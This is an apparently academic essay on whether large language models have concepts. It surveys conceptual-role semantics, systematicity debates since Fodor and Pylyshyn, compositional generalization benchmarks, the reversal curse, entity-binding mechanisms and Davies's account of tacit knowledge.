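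Block answers that his theory always assigned this job to the second factor rather than to the inner role. The second factor might consist of causal links between a thinker's states and the things they refer to. It also seems to provide a standard of error, since the traveller's message is false if "water" refers to the substance on Earth.

But the two factors can conflict. Suppose that both dogs and foxes cause a child to think "dog", and that she always infers that the animal is somebody's pet. When she sees a fox, we want to say that she has mistaken it for a dog, which requires giving the inner role priority over the causes. In the traveller's case we gave the causes priority, since everything he believed about water was just as true of XYZ. A two-factor theory therefore needs a rule about which factor takes priority in which cases.

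Other defenders of conceptual roles deny that reference needs a separate explanation. They hold a deflationary theory of truth, on which truth is fully captured by the principle that the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*. Anyone who can say which proposition a thought expresses can then trivially state its truth conditions. But this assumes that the thought's conceptual role determines which proposition it expresses.

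Peacocke's determination theory settles the meaning of "and" from its role in inference. For concepts of things in the world, he says the meaning depends on both the possession condition and the world, so roles alone don't settle it. According to a review of his later book *Truly Understood* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he came to give truth and reference a deeper part in explaining what it is to have a concept.

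### Learning roles from text

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. It uses "coconut" correctly in conversation but couldn't pick out a coconut. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text can't acquire meanings. But about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey, cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), thought that such a model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

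Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that reference doesn't determine meaning. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or stamps too small to see, and people who had never considered such things would still recognise them as stamps. Very roughly, something is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. "Stamp" therefore gets its meaning from its relations to concepts such as payment and delivery. A model that has learned these relations has learned an important part of what the word means.

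Piantadosi and Hill think text can teach a model these relations because people's concepts produced the text, just as an astronomer can build a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements. They also mention a mathematical result from 1980 showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a series of measurements of only one dimension. Text might similarly preserve much of the structure of the thinking behind it. They don't claim that models' concepts match people's perfectly, and they allow that reference is part of the role of some concepts.

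In 2024 Piantadosi and other colleagues argued that vectors, the lists of numbers that networks compute with, can do what concepts have to do. Vectors can represent similarity because similar concepts can have vectors that point in similar directions. It is less obvious how vectors could represent logic, but Piantadosi and Hill suggest they could do so through Church encoding, a technique in which the elements of one system represent those of another by interacting in the same way.

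One example uses the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a rule that combines a vector **p** = (*p*₁, *p*₂) with a vector **q** to give *p*₁**q** + *p*₂(0, 1).

| **p** | **q** | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If (1, 0) stands for true and (0, 1) for false, this operation is "and". The numbers get these meanings only from how they interact, and don't themselves resemble truth or conjunction.

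The example also illustrates the objection about reference. If (0, 1) stands for true instead, the same pattern of interactions computes "or", because the result is true whenever at least one of the inputs is. To decide between the two readings, we need to know what the system does with its results. If it asserts the sentences to which it assigns (1, 0) and acts on them, then (1, 0) plays the role of truth. Peacocke's condition for "and" avoids the problem because it concerns which conclusions a thinker accepts. Similarly, some of a network's vectors must connect with something like acceptance, so it isn't enough to study how the vectors relate to one another.

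### Predicting a sentence and inferring it

Millière and Buckner raise several doubts about Piantadosi and Hill's argument. The most serious is that the statistical relations a model learns may only resemble inferences. A model might continue "the bridge is closed" with a remark about traffic because the two often occur together, without inferring one from the other.

That the relations are statistical doesn't settle this. Hartry Field proposed in 1977 that two sentences have the same conceptual role if, given any other sentence, they are equally probable. By probability, Field meant how strongly a thinker would believe a sentence. In its basic training, a language model learns how likely a sentence is to come next in a text, which can be very different. Block observes that someone who learns that Felix is a cat can infer that Felix weighs more than 0.01 grams. This inference is almost certain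 to be true, but almost nobody would write it down, so it is a very improbable continuation of "Felix is a cat".

Cases like this one can help distinguish inference from familiarity. A model that correctly answers a question about Felix's weight does more than reproduce common sequences of sentences. It probably hasn't stored an answer to every such question either. Harman calculated that reasoning by conditional probabilities would require about a billion of them for only thirty pieces of evidence, and that each additional piece would double the number. A system that answers a wide range of questions correctly must work out many of its answers from something more compact.

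A model might represent an inference without drawing it, as people do. Michael Dummett suggested that the old insult "Boche" gets its meaning from two inferences, from "he is German" to "he is Boche" and from "he is Boche" to "he is cruel". Timothy Williamson objected that most people understand the word without making either inference. A model that has learned from millions of writers must be able to continue arguments whose conclusions it would reject if asked. To show that an inference belongs to the model's own reasoning, a tester would have to check whether it also affects what the model says elsewhere and what it does.

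### Adding pictures and tools

Millière and Buckner's other reason for doubt is that the roles Block described run from sensory input to behaviour, and language models don't straightforwardly have either. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise argues that even a theory that bases meaning on inference must ground it in some interaction with the world, by linking what a speaker sees to her saying "this is a cat" and what she says to what she does.

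Many current models accept images, and many act through tools, for instance by running a program and reading its output. If inner roles only need inputs and outputs at the edge of the system, these abilities largely answer the doubt. Block described such roles as ending roughly at the skin, and mentioned a narrower version that counts signals from the sense organs as inputs and signals from the brain's motor areas as outputs. Numbers from a camera then seem as good an input as signals from a retina, and a command to a route-planning program could reasonably count as behaviour.

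A model that has a camera and a set of tools also needs the same concept to connect them. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) describes a concept as an element of reasoning that also gives the thinker access to information in perceptual, motor and evaluative systems. A model might describe barriers in a photograph but fail to take them into account when planning a journey. A tester could show it a photograph of barriers across a bridge, with no text about a closure, and ask it to plan a delivery. If it chose another route because of the barriers, its state would have a role connecting something like perception to something like action.

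On Harman's version, a text-only model already has an indirect connection to bridges through the people who wrote about them, so adding pictures and tools changes less than one might expect. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models get around the problem of connecting symbols to the world by using content that people have already connected to it. But a photograph taken this morning shows the state of a bridge whether or not anyone has described it, though the model may still depend on human descriptions to interpret the photograph.

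The difference the additions make also depends on the concept. Perception matters much more to the concept of red than to the concept of a prime number, so a text-only model could come closer to having the second. Piantadosi and Hill noted in 2022 that even models trained on images couldn't simulate situations in which their own behaviour affected their surroundings, and lacked knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's use of words. Tools help with the first limitation, because a model can detect that a command has failed and try another. They don't by themselves give it goals that would make a closed bridge matter to it.

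### Testing the role of "mop"

General arguments about roles can't show which roles a model has learned. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs* (Musker and Pavlick, 2024) tests for a particular one, taken from a psychological theory of how people understand words for artefacts such as "mop", "pencil" and "whistle". According to the theory, people relate the outcome of using an object to its history, its physical structure, the user's goal and the user's action. Structure and action affect the outcome directly, while history and goal affect it mainly through structure and action. Once someone knows what an object is made of, the reason its maker made it should matter much less.

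Psychologists tested this on people in 2004. In one story, Jane makes an object for wiping up water by attaching a bundle of thick cloth to a stick, and John later presses it against a spill. Other versions change one factor, for example by replacing the cloth with plastic bags. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that John wiped up the spill. They also judged whether the story illustrated the function of a mop and whether it was appropriate to call the object a mop.

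Musker and Pavlick gave the same stories to GPT-3, GPT-4 and Falcon-40B. The table shows how much changing one factor in the story lowered the rating for the outcome, averaged across mops, pencils and whistles.

| Factor changed | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| Goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

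GPT-4's ratings followed the human pattern closely. GPT-3 lowered its rating by four points when the object had the wrong history, although a mop works equally well whatever its maker intended. Falcon-40B's ratings hardly changed when plastic bags replaced cloth. But GPT-3 had passed a simple test of whether it understood the words, so a model can appear to use "mop" competently and still lack this part of the word's role in inference.

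Musker and Pavlick also asked for yes-or-no answers. GPT-4's answers correlated with the human data at 0.88, and GPT-3's correlated at 0.81 in one version of the experiment. The models differed much less in their overall agreement with the human data than in which factors they treated as important.

The models are now old, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. The stories had also been in print for years, so GPT-4's training data may have included them or discussions of them. Musker and Pavlick were reluctant to conclude from success on such tests that a model processes concepts as people do. Using new objects that no text describes could make the experiment more convincing, because a model would have to work out what each object can do from its structure.

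### Stating a definition and applying it

A model can also have one part of a concept's role without another part that normally goes with it in people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which a model states a definition correctly but fails to apply it. For example, a model might explain that nobody can drive across a closed bridge and then plan a route over one.

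Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone questions" for questions that a person could normally answer correctly only if she understood the concept. Examiners rely on such questions because people who can define something can usually also recognise examples of it. Mancoridis and colleagues found that models often answered keystone questions correctly without understanding the concept, and concluded that researchers need to reconsider widely trusted benchmarks. Newer models may fail less often, but a correct definition would still be weak evidence that a model can apply the concept unless the two abilities go together in models as they do in people.

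On Block's graded view, a model that can only give the definition has a concept that partly resembles ours. On Peacocke's view, the answer depends on the concept. The possession condition for red requires a thinker to apply the concept to things she sees, so giving a definition wouldn't be enough to have it.

Attributing content by inferential role also faces the problem of error. If a model consistently applies "closed" to bridges that are open to traffic, someone who attributes content by the word's whole role could say that the model has a different concept and applies it correctly. This defence is less plausible if the model also generates the statement that traffic can't cross a closed bridge, because its definition and its applications then conflict, and at least one must be wrong whichever concept it has.

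## Whether networks recombine what they have learned

A model that plans a detour around a closed bridge should also be able to plan one around a closed tunnel, if it has a concept of being closed that it can use for both. Philosophers and psychologists were already debating in the 1980s whether neural networks could reuse what they had learned in this way.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn tried to explain why people who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They contrasted native speakers with a traveller who learns a language from a phrase book. The traveller could learn to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like this. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that people build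 thoughts from parts, as they build sentences from words, so anyone who has the parts for one of these thoughts also has them for the other.

Symbolic systems, such as computer programs that operate on sentence-like structures, work in this way, but a neural network doesn't have to. A pattern of activation could represent that John loves the girl without containing a separate part for John, and training could produce that pattern without producing one that represents that the girl loves John. If a network has no structured representations, it doesn't explain why the ability to have one thought brings the ability to have others. If it does have them, it is only one way of building a symbolic system, much as a particular chip is one way of running a program, and it is the symbolic description that explains the thinking.

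Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language whose only sentences are *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A network could store them as a list. But if every speaker of the language turned out to have all four, an analysis into two names and a relation would explain why nobody has only three, and the list wouldn't.

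Symbolic systems don't strictly guarantee systematicity either. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that someone could write a grammar in which *a* may only come first and *b* may only come later. Such a grammar needs an extra restriction, so they call symbolic systems systematic "by default". The contrast with networks is therefore partly one of degree, because it takes special effort to create gaps in a symbolic system but may take special effort to avoid them in a network. Paul Smolensky, one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's main opponents, accepted that networks need ingenious design to be systematic. He proposed combining a vector for each role, such as the lover, with a vector for whoever fills it.

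A test for concepts needs less than Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for. According to the generality constraint, anyone who has the concepts in two thoughts must be able to recombine them. This doesn't imply that the thinker was bound to have concepts, just as requiring lifeguards to be able to swim doesn't imply that they were bound to learn. So a network that recombines its representations only because of its training could still have concepts. A tester needs to know whether this particular network recombines them and whether it uses the same internal elements each time, but not whether every network with the same design would do so.

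### Testing with held-out combinations

Evans suggested a way to test for recombination, which *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) uses to introduce experiments on networks. He imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, and another might have memorised each sentence separately, but both would use the language in the same way. To tell them apart, someone could teach them a sentence with a new name, "*z* is *F*", and check whether they also understood "*z* is *G*". The first speaker would understand all ten sentences with the new name, while the second would understand only the one they were taught.

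Researchers test networks in much the same way. For example, a network might learn to translate instructions into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. Ten verbs and ten endings make a hundred instructions. A researcher holds out twenty of them, two for each verb and two for each ending, and trains the network on the other eighty, so every verb and every ending still occurs in eight training instructions. A network that has only memorised its training data will get all eighty right and have to guess the rest. If it guesses at random among the hundred possible answers, it will get on average 0.2 of the twenty right. A score of 17 out of 20 would be good evidence that a network recombines what it has learned.

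A harder test holds out almost a whole row from training. The network sees "jump" by itself but never with any of nine possible endings, which leaves 91 instructions for training and nine for testing. If it got every training instruction right and every test instruction wrong, its overall score would be 91 per cent even though it couldn't recombine "jump" with anything.

The ten-line program that prints every pairing would also pass such a test, so passing doesn't establish that a network has concepts. Language models are also hard to test this way. Millière and Buckner point out that the training data are so vast that a researcher can rarely be sure a combination is new to the model. Most experiments therefore use small networks and artificial languages.

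### New words and new structures

The best-known early benchmark is SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018. One of its tests resembles the example with "jump". A later benchmark, COGS, requires a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) gives scores on both for a transformer trained in the ordinary way. The transformer made no errors on SCAN instructions like those it had seen, but it failed on 99 per cent of the new instructions with "jump". On COGS it was wrong only 6 per cent of the time when it had to use words in new ways. So the same kind of network can look incapable of recombination on one benchmark and quite good at it on another.

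Both of these tests put familiar words into familiar sentence structures. New structures are usually harder for a network. For example, a network might be trained on sentences such as "Emma saw the cat on the mat", in which "on the mat" always modifies the object, and then have to interpret "The cat on the mat saw Emma". Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers failed almost completely on such tests, though they did nearly perfectly on benchmarks that tested only new uses of words.

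Some of these failures came from the format of the benchmark. In COGS, the formula for "A balloon was drawn by Emma" calls the balloon *x*₁ and the drawing *x*₃, because "balloon" and "drawn" are words 1 and 3 of the sentence, counting from zero. The network therefore has to get both the numbers and the meaning right. It can also learn accidental connections between a structure and its place in the sentence, which fail when the structure appears elsewhere. Millière and Buckner cite work from 2024 in which researchers removed such connections without changing the sentences' meaning, and standard transformers then did much better on new structures.

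The difference between new words and new structures also affects how much a failure counts against a network's having concepts. Evans's constraint is about replacing one subject or predicate with another in a thought of the same form, so it doesn't require a thinker to understand ever longer or more complicated sentences. If a network can apply "bald" to everyone it can represent but misinterprets a sentence with four nested clauses, its productivity is limited, but that is no reason to deny that it has the concept of baldness.

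### Training a network to recombine

In a 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni trained a network by a method called meta-learning for compositionality. They gave it a long series of small artificial languages, each with new rules and new meanings for the words. Each input contained some examples from a language, followed by a new instruction to carry out. Training adjusted the weights to make the network better at such problems in general. During the final test the weights stayed fixed, so the network had to work out the new language from the examples in its input.

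In the test language, "dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Fep" meant that the circle before it appeared three times, so "dax fep" was red, red, red. "Blicket" put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" was green, red, green. "Kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after it, so "dax kiki lug" was blue, red. From these rules one can work out that "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

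Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then tried ten new instructions, getting 81 per cent of the answers right. The best network got every answer right when the researchers took its most probable response, and 82 per cent right when they sampled responses according to the network's probabilities. On the older benchmarks, a version of the method reduced the error rate for new uses of "jump" from 99 per cent to 0.2 per cent. It still failed every time on longer sequences in SCAN and on new sentence structures in COGS.

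The network also made some of the same kinds of error as people, such as translating every word into exactly one circle. But this resemblance comes partly from the training data, in which Lake and Baroni deliberately included such errors at about the rate people made them.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a version of the network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. They kept the examples the same but replaced the final instruction with a hundred others, generated at random from the same words. They then tried every way of assigning words to colours. The network was always right on 51 of the instructions, sometimes right on 24, and never right on 25.

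They looked closely at the instruction "A surround B after B thrice", where B is the colour that the examples show only by itself. It differs by one word from an instruction the network always got right. The network answered correctly for 1,993 of 4,320 assignments, or 46 per cent. Another 1,045 answers would be correct if the words were grouped differently, and counting these raises the score to 70 per cent. The network was right 62 per cent of the time when B was green and 16 per cent when it was yellow, although colour has nothing to do with the rule. Changing the order of the examples improved its performance but didn't remove the differences.

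The network also couldn't learn a word that meant "repeat once" or "repeat nine times". Every rule in its training had produced between two and eight circles. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules that produced four circles, it couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", even though its training included rules that produced three and five.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, question how new the test languages were. Of the 200 languages they checked, 179 used a combination of rules that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which words and colours were involved. On its worst language, the network answered 41 per cent of the instructions correctly and kept confusing "twice" with "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but a careful reader could have worked out the difference from the other examples.

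The critics have shown that the network doesn't have a general ability to learn rules. Lake and Baroni largely conceded this, saying that their method doesn't prepare a network for languages unlike those in its training. The critics haven't shown that people would do better on the same instructions, since they didn't test people. But they are probably right that a person who had learned "three times" and "five times" would have no trouble with "four times".

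The result about colours is the most troubling for a test of concepts. If the network used a single element for "surround" with every colour, it is hard to see why it should do so much worse with yellow than with green. In a grid, a column would have correct entries for some names and unreliable ones for others. A tester who required only a reasonable range of combinations might still credit the network with a concept of surrounding, though not one that works equally well for all the colours it can represent.

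These experiments matter for language models because those models also learn from examples in their input without changing their weights. Russin and colleagues suggest that ordinary training on text can be seen as a kind of meta-learning, since predicting varied documents rewards a network for working out the rules of each. In a smaller experiment, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many related tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that its examples left out. If ordinary training is a kind of meta-learning, language models could be good at recombining what they have just read without being equally good at recombining what they learned during training.

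### The reversal curse

A failure known as the reversal curse is evidence for such a difference. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". They then asked it questions that gave the description and required the name. When the training sentences had put the description first, the model gave the right name 97 per cent of the time. When they had put the name first, it hardly ever did, and it assigned the right name no higher a probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases and examples of other facts in both orders made no difference.

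The researchers also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33 per cent of the time. Models had no difficulty reversing a fact that was in the prompt, so they understood what it meant for one person to be another's child, but they often couldn't retrieve the fact from memory when given the parent's name.

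The generality constraint requires only that a thinker be able to entertain the recombined thought. A model that can interpret "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" in its prompt can presumably do that, so this isn't quite a failure of the constraint. But what the model has learned doesn't play the full role that a belief normally plays. A person who believes that Daphne Barrington directed the film can usually use that belief to answer questions about her and about the film.

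Reversing a sentence also doesn't always produce a valid inference. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that the correct test is whether a model can use the appropriate inverse relation. From "Ann is Ben's parent", it should infer "Ben is Ann's child", not "Ben is Ann's parent".

The curse seems to come from how models learn. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer. The transformer's weights form a kind of table, with one block linking the first item to the second and another linking the second to the first. Training only on forward facts fills the first block and leaves the second at zero. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from controlled experiments, in which networks trained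 on facts in both orders did about equally well in each direction. This suggests that the problem was word order, not an inability to understand inverse relations.

One remedy is to hide some of the words in each training sentence and make the network fill them in, so that it sometimes has to work out the first name from the rest. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two versions. In one, a network read each sentence in both directions and filled in the gaps. In the other, a standard left-to-right model read a sentence with gaps and then had to reproduce it in full. The table shows how often each could recall a fact in an order it hadn't seen.

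| Facts | Reading both ways | Left to right, with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense objects | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Ordinary next-word training still gave results near zero, and so did both remedies if the researchers never hid the first name. The two columns aren't a fair comparison because in two of the three rows the networks also differed in size and earlier training.

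Coda-Forno and colleagues then examined what the successful networks had learned. If a network stored one fact and could use it in either direction, its activations for the fact and for its reverse should be related in some special way. The two activations were far apart. The researchers also subtracted one from the other and trained a probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between unrelated facts. In the left-to-right model, the probe couldn't distinguish them. The networks therefore seem to have stored each fact twice, once for each direction. A more complicated relation could still exist, because the probe could only detect simple ones.

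Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trace the reversal curse to how networks represent people and things. When they gave transformers a single ready-made element for each person, instead of a name made of several tokens, the networks learned to reverse facts without special training. The networks scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means the right answer always came first and 0.5 means it always came second. Wang and Sun suggest that an ordinary model has one representation of a person when it reads her name and another when it is about to produce the name, and that nothing in its training makes the two match.

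Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised a similar arrangement in 1988. Some researchers had proposed that a network could have one element for John as the person who loves and another for John as the person who is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the two elements would then be no more closely related than any other pair, so it would be a mystery why anyone who could think that John loves the girl could also think that the girl loves John. If Wang and Sun are right, ordinary training can produce something like this arrangement for facts in a model's weights. A tester who finds a state that corresponds to Daphne Barrington in one kind of question therefore shouldn't assume that the network uses the same state in the other kind.

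These experiments used fairly small models and invented facts, so they don't show how often the best current models fail on everyday questions. A model may have seen many well-known facts in both orders. But the result from April 2026 suggests that the reversal curse still affects ordinary next-word training, and that a model can stop making the error without acquiring one representation of the fact that covers both orders.

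### How models keep track of who has what

Models do better with facts in the prompt, and researchers have partly worked out how. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a model short texts, for example one placing Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital without naming either city, and then asked where one of the people lived. To answer, the model has to keep Alice together with France and Bob with Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt propose that it does this in four steps:

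1. It sets up a separate marker for each pair, which doesn't depend on who or what is in the pair.
2. It adds a vector for the first marker to its activation for "Alice", and a vector for the second to its activation for "Bob".
3. It adds matching vectors to its activations for "France" and "Thailand".
4. When the question mentions Bob, it looks for the country whose marker matches his.

To test this, they calculated the average difference between the markers and used it to swap them. If the proposal is right, swapping only the countries' markers or only the people's markers should change the model's answers to Bangkok for Alice and Paris for Bob. Swapping both should restore the original answers, because each person's marker would again match the right country's. The table shows how often the model, Meta's LLaMA-30B, gave the answer that fitted the original text.

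| Markers exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Using random vectors instead of the markers had almost no effect on the answers, so merely disturbing the model doesn't explain the results. Moving the activations to different positions in the text also made little difference, which counts against the idea that the model simply relies on word order.

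Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied, and markers from one task also worked in others. This is better evidence of recombination than a list of correct answers, because it identifies an element for France that can go with any marker, and therefore with any person. But the mechanism isn't universal, since Feng and Steinhardt also describe a question-answering task in which a model connected the items directly.

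The markers also differ from the symbols in a computer program because they vary continuously. The closer two markers are, the harder it is for the model to distinguish them, much as the pigeon had trouble with 44 and 50. A model that had to track many similar pairs might confuse some of them, even if it had an element for every person and country.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) investigates a similar ability in a transformer trained from scratch on artificial programs of 17 lines. A shorter program might set *a* to 3, set *b* to *a*, and then ask for the value of *b*. The transformer would have to find the line that sets *b*, follow the reference to *a*, and carry the value 3 to the place where it gives its answer. A conventional computer would store each variable's value at an address in its memory, but the transformer had no such memory built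 in. Interventions on its activations showed that it had learned to store information in the list of numbers for each token, and that particular attention components moved this information from one list to another.

Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether such mechanisms amount to a symbolic system. The answer matters a great deal for the second half of Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma, because if the transformer has learned to implement a symbolic system, it is no rival to symbolic theories of the mind. But that would not count against the claim that the network has concepts, since a network that implemented a symbolic system would have elements that recur in different thoughts, as the generality constraint requires.

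### Steps that work for any content

Shea's *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks* offers another way to describe what these mechanisms add. A network trained to recognise pictures might go from a certain pattern of shapes and colours to the label "train". This step usually gives the right answer, but only because that pattern tends to come from pictures of trains, and it would be useless for recognising cherries. Shea calls such steps content-specific. By contrast, someone who knows that all sparrows fly and that Abe is a sparrow can infer that Abe flies, and the same inference would work for salmon and swimming. This step is non-content-specific, because what makes it good doesn't depend on what the thoughts are about.

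Shea applies the distinction to patterns of activation, which are the states that represent things, and not to the arithmetic that produces them. This is a reply to the possible objection that a network always does the same thing, since it multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up whatever the picture shows. A network may use the same arithmetic for every picture and still have to learn separately what to do with pictures of trains and pictures of cherries.

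Shea argues that human concepts take part in both kinds of step and connect them. A person who sees a cat thinks that it is a cat because they have learned to link a certain look with cats. They can then use the same concept in an inference that would work equally well for dogs.

Feng and Steinhardt's task seems to require both kinds. To find which country belongs to Bob, the model matches markers, and it does this in the same way for any person and country. To get from Thailand to Bangkok, it has to use a particular fact it learned in training, which would not help with France. If both steps use the same element for Thailand, that element does something very like what Shea says concepts do.

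Shea's distinction also helps explain the reversal curse. A model may learn a fact in training only as a specific link from the first item to the second, which would explain why it can't get from the second item back to the first. It can do this when the same fact is in the prompt, because it can then use a general procedure for looking up one part of the fact from another.

### Absurd combinations and difficult proofs

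Philosophers disagree about whether a thinker has to be able to combine concepts from categories that don't fit together, as in "Caesar is a prime number". Language models can process such sentences, but they might treat them merely as strings of words that rarely occur together. Michael Lepori and colleagues studied this in *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025). They found directions in the activations of several models that distinguish sentences about improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, baking a cake in a helmet is improbable, baking it in a block of ice that never melts is impossible, and baking it in a Tuesday is nonsensical. The activations distinguished such categories more reliably than earlier tests had suggested and helped predict how people would classify the sentences.

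This suggests that the models don't treat every odd combination alike. It doesn't settle whether "Caesar is a prime number" expresses a thought, because the models could be responding to the absurdity of the sentence's meaning or, if it has no meaning, to the fact that its words don't fit together. It also doesn't show that the models can use the combination in an inference.

Models have also proved open mathematical problems. In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen", Scott Aaronson reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard it is to calculate a certain quantity from a matrix. The models couldn't have looked these proofs up in a store of ready-made answers, since the proofs didn't exist until the models wrote them, so they must have combined familiar mathematical ideas in new ways.

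But such a proof doesn't show which of a model's internal states, if any, is its concept of a matrix. One state could be active whenever matrices come up, or several states could each handle a different kind of problem. Some of the recombination may also happen outside the network's activations. A model that writes out its reasoning can put two ideas next to each other in its text and then read them back as input. In that case, the written symbols would serve some of the functions that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected symbols in the head to serve.

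## Whether one internal cause serves all cases of a common pattern

A network can reach the right answers in more than one way. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) gives the example of a small network that completes sentences about landmarks in two cities. It answers "Paris" to "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and to similar sentences about the Sacré Coeur, and "Berlin" to sentences about the Brandenburg Gate. The network may have learned one mechanism that handles every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, or a separate link from each sentence to its answer. If every sentence tested has its own link, the two designs give the same answers.

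Holding some combinations back from training doesn't rule out separate links, because a system like the device with sixteen unconnected mechanisms could still have an entry for every combination, including those held back.

W. V. Quine made a similar point against Noam Chomsky in 1970. To explain how people speak, Chomsky had appealed to grammatical rules that they know but can't state. Quine objected that different sets of rules can fit everything a speaker says, and asked what could make it true that she is guided by one set and not another. Evans and Martin Davies answered that these sets can differ in what they imply about causes inside the speaker.

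### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

In work from 1989 to 1991, Davies described a kind of knowledge that falls between two others. A program that looks up the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge. A system whose answers merely fit a rule conforms to it, but it may conform to many other rules too. Between these is tacit knowledge, which a system has if it meets three conditions:

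1. **Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs represent something, as sentences about landmarks and the names of cities do.
2. **Causal systematicity.** When several transitions from input to output share a pattern, a single mechanism produces them all, and it corresponds to that pattern.
3. **Syntactic structure.** The inputs that fit the pattern share a physical property, and this property engages the mechanism.

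The shape of a key is a syntactic property in Davies's sense because it determines which lock the key opens, regardless of its label. "Syntactic" doesn't refer to grammar here. In the landmark network, the syntactic property might be the activity of a particular unit that responds to every sentence about the Eiffel Tower.

An experimenter can test for causal systematicity by altering one part of the network and seeing which answers change.

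| Design of the network | Answers that change when one mechanism is altered |
|---|---|
| One mechanism per sentence | One sentence about the Eiffel Tower |
| One mechanism per landmark | Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower |
| One mechanism per city | Every sentence about the Eiffel Tower or the Sacré Coeur |

The answers that an intervention leaves unchanged matter as much as those it changes. Cutting the power would affect every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, even in a network that had memorised each one, but the power supply doesn't correspond to any pattern in the sentences. Budding therefore expects a common cause to be involved in all transitions of one type and in no others.

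A network can also be causally systematic for one pattern and not for another. If it has one mechanism per landmark, it processes all sentences about the Eiffel Tower in the same way, but its mechanisms for two landmarks in Paris are unconnected, even though both produce the word "Paris". This matters for the generality constraint, which is about the parts of thoughts. A mechanism for the whole fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris could handle any number of paraphrases and still contain nothing that the network uses for any other fact about Paris.

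### From concepts to a language of thought

Davies also used causal systematicity to argue that thinkers must have a language of thought, a system of inner representations with sentence-like structure. His *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991) bases the argument on our ordinary conception of ourselves as thinkers. The route from the generality constraint goes roughly like this:

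1. Anyone who has thoughts can recombine them as the generality constraint requires, so her thoughts involve concepts that she can use in many other thoughts.
2. Having a concept involves finding certain inferences compelling because of their form, as in Peacocke's condition for "and".
3. If the form of these inferences is what makes them compelling, the causal processes behind them must have something in common that corresponds to the form.
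4. A common mechanism can respond to all the premises of that form only if the states that carry them share a property that engages it.
5. The thinker's states therefore have syntactic structure, and her reasoning depends on it.

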